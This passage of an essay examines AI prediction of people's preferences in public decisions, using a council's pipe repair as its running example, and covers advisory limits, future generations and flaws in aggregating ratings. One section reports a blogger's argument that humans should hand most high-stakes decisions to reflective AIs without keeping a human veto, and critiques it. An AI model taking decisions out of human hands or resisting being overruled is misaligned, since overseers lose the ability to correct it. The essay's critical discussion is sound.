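This avoids having an AI decide what is good for everyone, but people may not agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could then use norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Someone would have to predict that agreement, and the prediction could be wrong in the same ways as a predicted rating. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree more easily on standards than on a ranking of all outcomes, which is plausible for rules such as "tell residents the true condition of the pipes".

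### Predictions that only advise

Another way to limit the damage is to keep predictions out of the decision. Lim and Savulescu (2026), in *AI preference prediction and policy making*, distinguish between using AI to learn what the public thinks and using it as part of the decision procedure. They also distinguish predictions about individuals from predictions about groups, and predicted preferences from inferences about the values behind them. They suggest that policymakers could use predictions to find likely objections to a policy, check their beliefs about whether people would accept it, and help justify the policy.

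The council could learn more about how to handle the pipe repair from an inference about residents' values than from a predicted rating. If residents object mainly because they fear for local shops, the council can compensate shopkeepers and still lay the pipes. If the model infers the wrong reason, the council would waste money on compensation, but it could discover the mistake by talking to residents.

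Other papers propose similar limits. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models could strengthen public debate but should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, because reconciling people with conflicting interests and values requires fair and transparent procedures. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), Revel and Pénigaud support using AI to discover where people might agree but warn against letting it produce binding decisions. These limits don't make predictions more accurate, but they leave people with the chance to notice mistakes and the authority to correct them, provided that officials don't come to approve whatever the system recommends.

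### Handing decisions to AIs that reflect

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, argues for the opposite course in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He wants AIs eventually to make most high-stakes decisions. These AIs would study moral arguments and change their values when they found good reasons to, instead of only estimating people's interests by present standards.

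The argument compares people with the AIs that might replace them. Developers could make AIs more compassionate and honest than evolution made people. AIs could also become far more intelligent and decide fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. Almost every past society committed grave moral wrongs without recognising them, so ours probably does too, and an AI that only copied present values would preserve those mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people would ignore good advice on such matters. For example, if an AI told them that the suffering of wild animals was hugely important, most would carry on as before.

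The proposal comes with conditions. Before a handover, there should be strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, that they reason well about philosophy, and that their values are stable but open to argument. They should also have made good decisions in less important roles, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog considers several objections:

- *People would lose their say.* The reply is that most future minds may be digital, and a future run by people might give them no say at all. People could also keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with more distant resources.
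- *The AIs' values might seem alien.* Human values will also drift over long periods, the post answers, and without careful reflection they may drift towards whatever spreads best.
- *A company or government could build AIs that serve itself.* The post suggests acting only when AIs from several developers agree on a plan.
- *People could keep a veto.* The post compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

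The chess comparison depends on our being able to tell who is right about ethics. Anyone can see that Carlsen wins at chess, but ethics has no comparable results to check, as the post partly acknowledges. One test it suggests is to ask professional philosophers whether AIs do philosophy better than the best humans. The philosophers' answers would be ratings, and the AIs would have an incentive to sound convincing. The test would also be least reliable on questions where the AIs are right and the philosophers are wrong, which is where the case for a handover is strongest.

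Agreement between different developers' AIs offers less protection if the AIs share the same opinions. In Fulay and colleagues' study, four models from two companies took the same default position on 16 of the 20 contested statements. A handover is also hard to reverse. If it happens early, Bentham's Bulldog recommends giving people a legal way to take back control, but that would work only if the AIs kept complying with it.

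Past moral errors are a good reason not to fix today's values permanently, and they count against any system that predicts present ratings and then stops learning. But they don't show that AIs must make the decisions. A council could ask a reflective AI to look for moral mistakes in its plans and still make the decision itself, though it might ignore what the AI finds.

### People no rating reaches

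Doctors already have to decide for people who cannot say what they want. Rid and Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which uses data from many people to infer what treatment an unconscious patient would probably choose. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) discusses how such predictions could be tailored to individuals. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stay the same, but about 30 per cent change unpredictably. So a model might correctly predict what a healthy person wants for a future illness but be wrong about what they will want once ill.

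These patients had wishes before they lost the ability to express them, and the predictor can learn from similar people who can still answer. It has neither kind of evidence about future generations. The decision will also partly shape their lives. If a city lets its water supply fail, for example, its children may grow up expecting less.

A system trained on present ratings can account for future people only as far as present raters care about them, and Gabriel notes that this concern probably fades with distance. Suppose postponing the repair benefits each of 100 present residents by 2 points and harms each of 300 later residents by 5. If everyone counts equally, postponement loses 1,300 points overall. If present residents give later ones a tenth of the weight they give themselves, postponement gains 200 − 150 = 50 points. A perfect predictor of their ratings would then score postponement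 higher than prompt repair. Gabriel thinks concern for future people is better grounded in the idea that they matter in their own right.

Estimating interests directly would let the city count later residents without asking them. But some plans also affect how many people will exist. One plan might lead to a town of 1,000 people with a well-being of 10 each, and another to a town of 20,000 with a well-being of 1 each. If only total well-being matters, the larger town is better, by 20,000 to 10,000. Under critical-level theories, an extra life is good only if its well-being exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 2, the smaller town scores 8,000 and the larger one −20,000. Data about people's lives can't settle which view is right, so the designers of an interest predictor have to build in an answer. The same is true of whether animals count, and how much.

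### What an average conceals

Even among people who can answer, combining their ratings can hide serious harm to a few. Suppose 90 residents rate a cheap drainage plan 80, and the other 10 rate it 0 because it would flood their homes. Everyone rates a more expensive plan 70. The cheap plan wins with an average of 72. Comparisons hide even more, because they record only that those 10 residents prefer the expensive plan, not how much they would lose under the cheap one.

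Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that training on many people's pooled comparisons is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. The result can therefore depend on which other options people happened to rate. Suppose 55 residents prefer repairing the pipes to postponing the repair, and 45 prefer postponing, so repair wins. The city then adds a third plan, which is to postpone the repair and cancel inspections.

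| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Repair | Postpone | Postpone, no inspections |
| 45 | Postpone | Postpone, no inspections | Repair |

Repair gets 110 points and postponement gets 145. Adding the new plan reverses the decision, even though it is nobody's favourite and nobody has changed their mind. Anyone who chooses which plans the residents compare can therefore influence the outcome.

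A worldwide average also hides differences between places. The Moral Machine experiment collected millions of people's views on whom a driverless car should save in an emergency, and three strong preferences stood out: saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* points out that the strength of these preferences varied between groups of countries. In the Eastern group, people cared more about saving those who obeyed the law than about saving the young. In the Southern group, the preference for saving people of high status was nearly as strong as the preference for saving the young. The paper recommends treating such data as one input to deliberation, so that even a widespread preference still has to withstand moral criticism.

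Designers can also change whose ratings count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people a decision could harm most, who often know more about the harm. Another option they suggest, for serious disputes, is to give all the weight to the person most opposed. Either rule could protect the 10 households from the flood. But the second would also let one resident who hates roadworks block a repair that everyone else needs, unless someone first judges whether the objection is reasonable.

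Unanimous approval can mislead as well. Suppose half the residents support a new water main because they expect it to bring new housing, and the other half because they expect it to keep new housing out. Everyone rates the plan 80, but half of them will be disappointed whatever happens. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, the best-known mathematical argument for adding up people's preferences, avoids such cases by assuming that everyone has the same beliefs about what each option will lead to.
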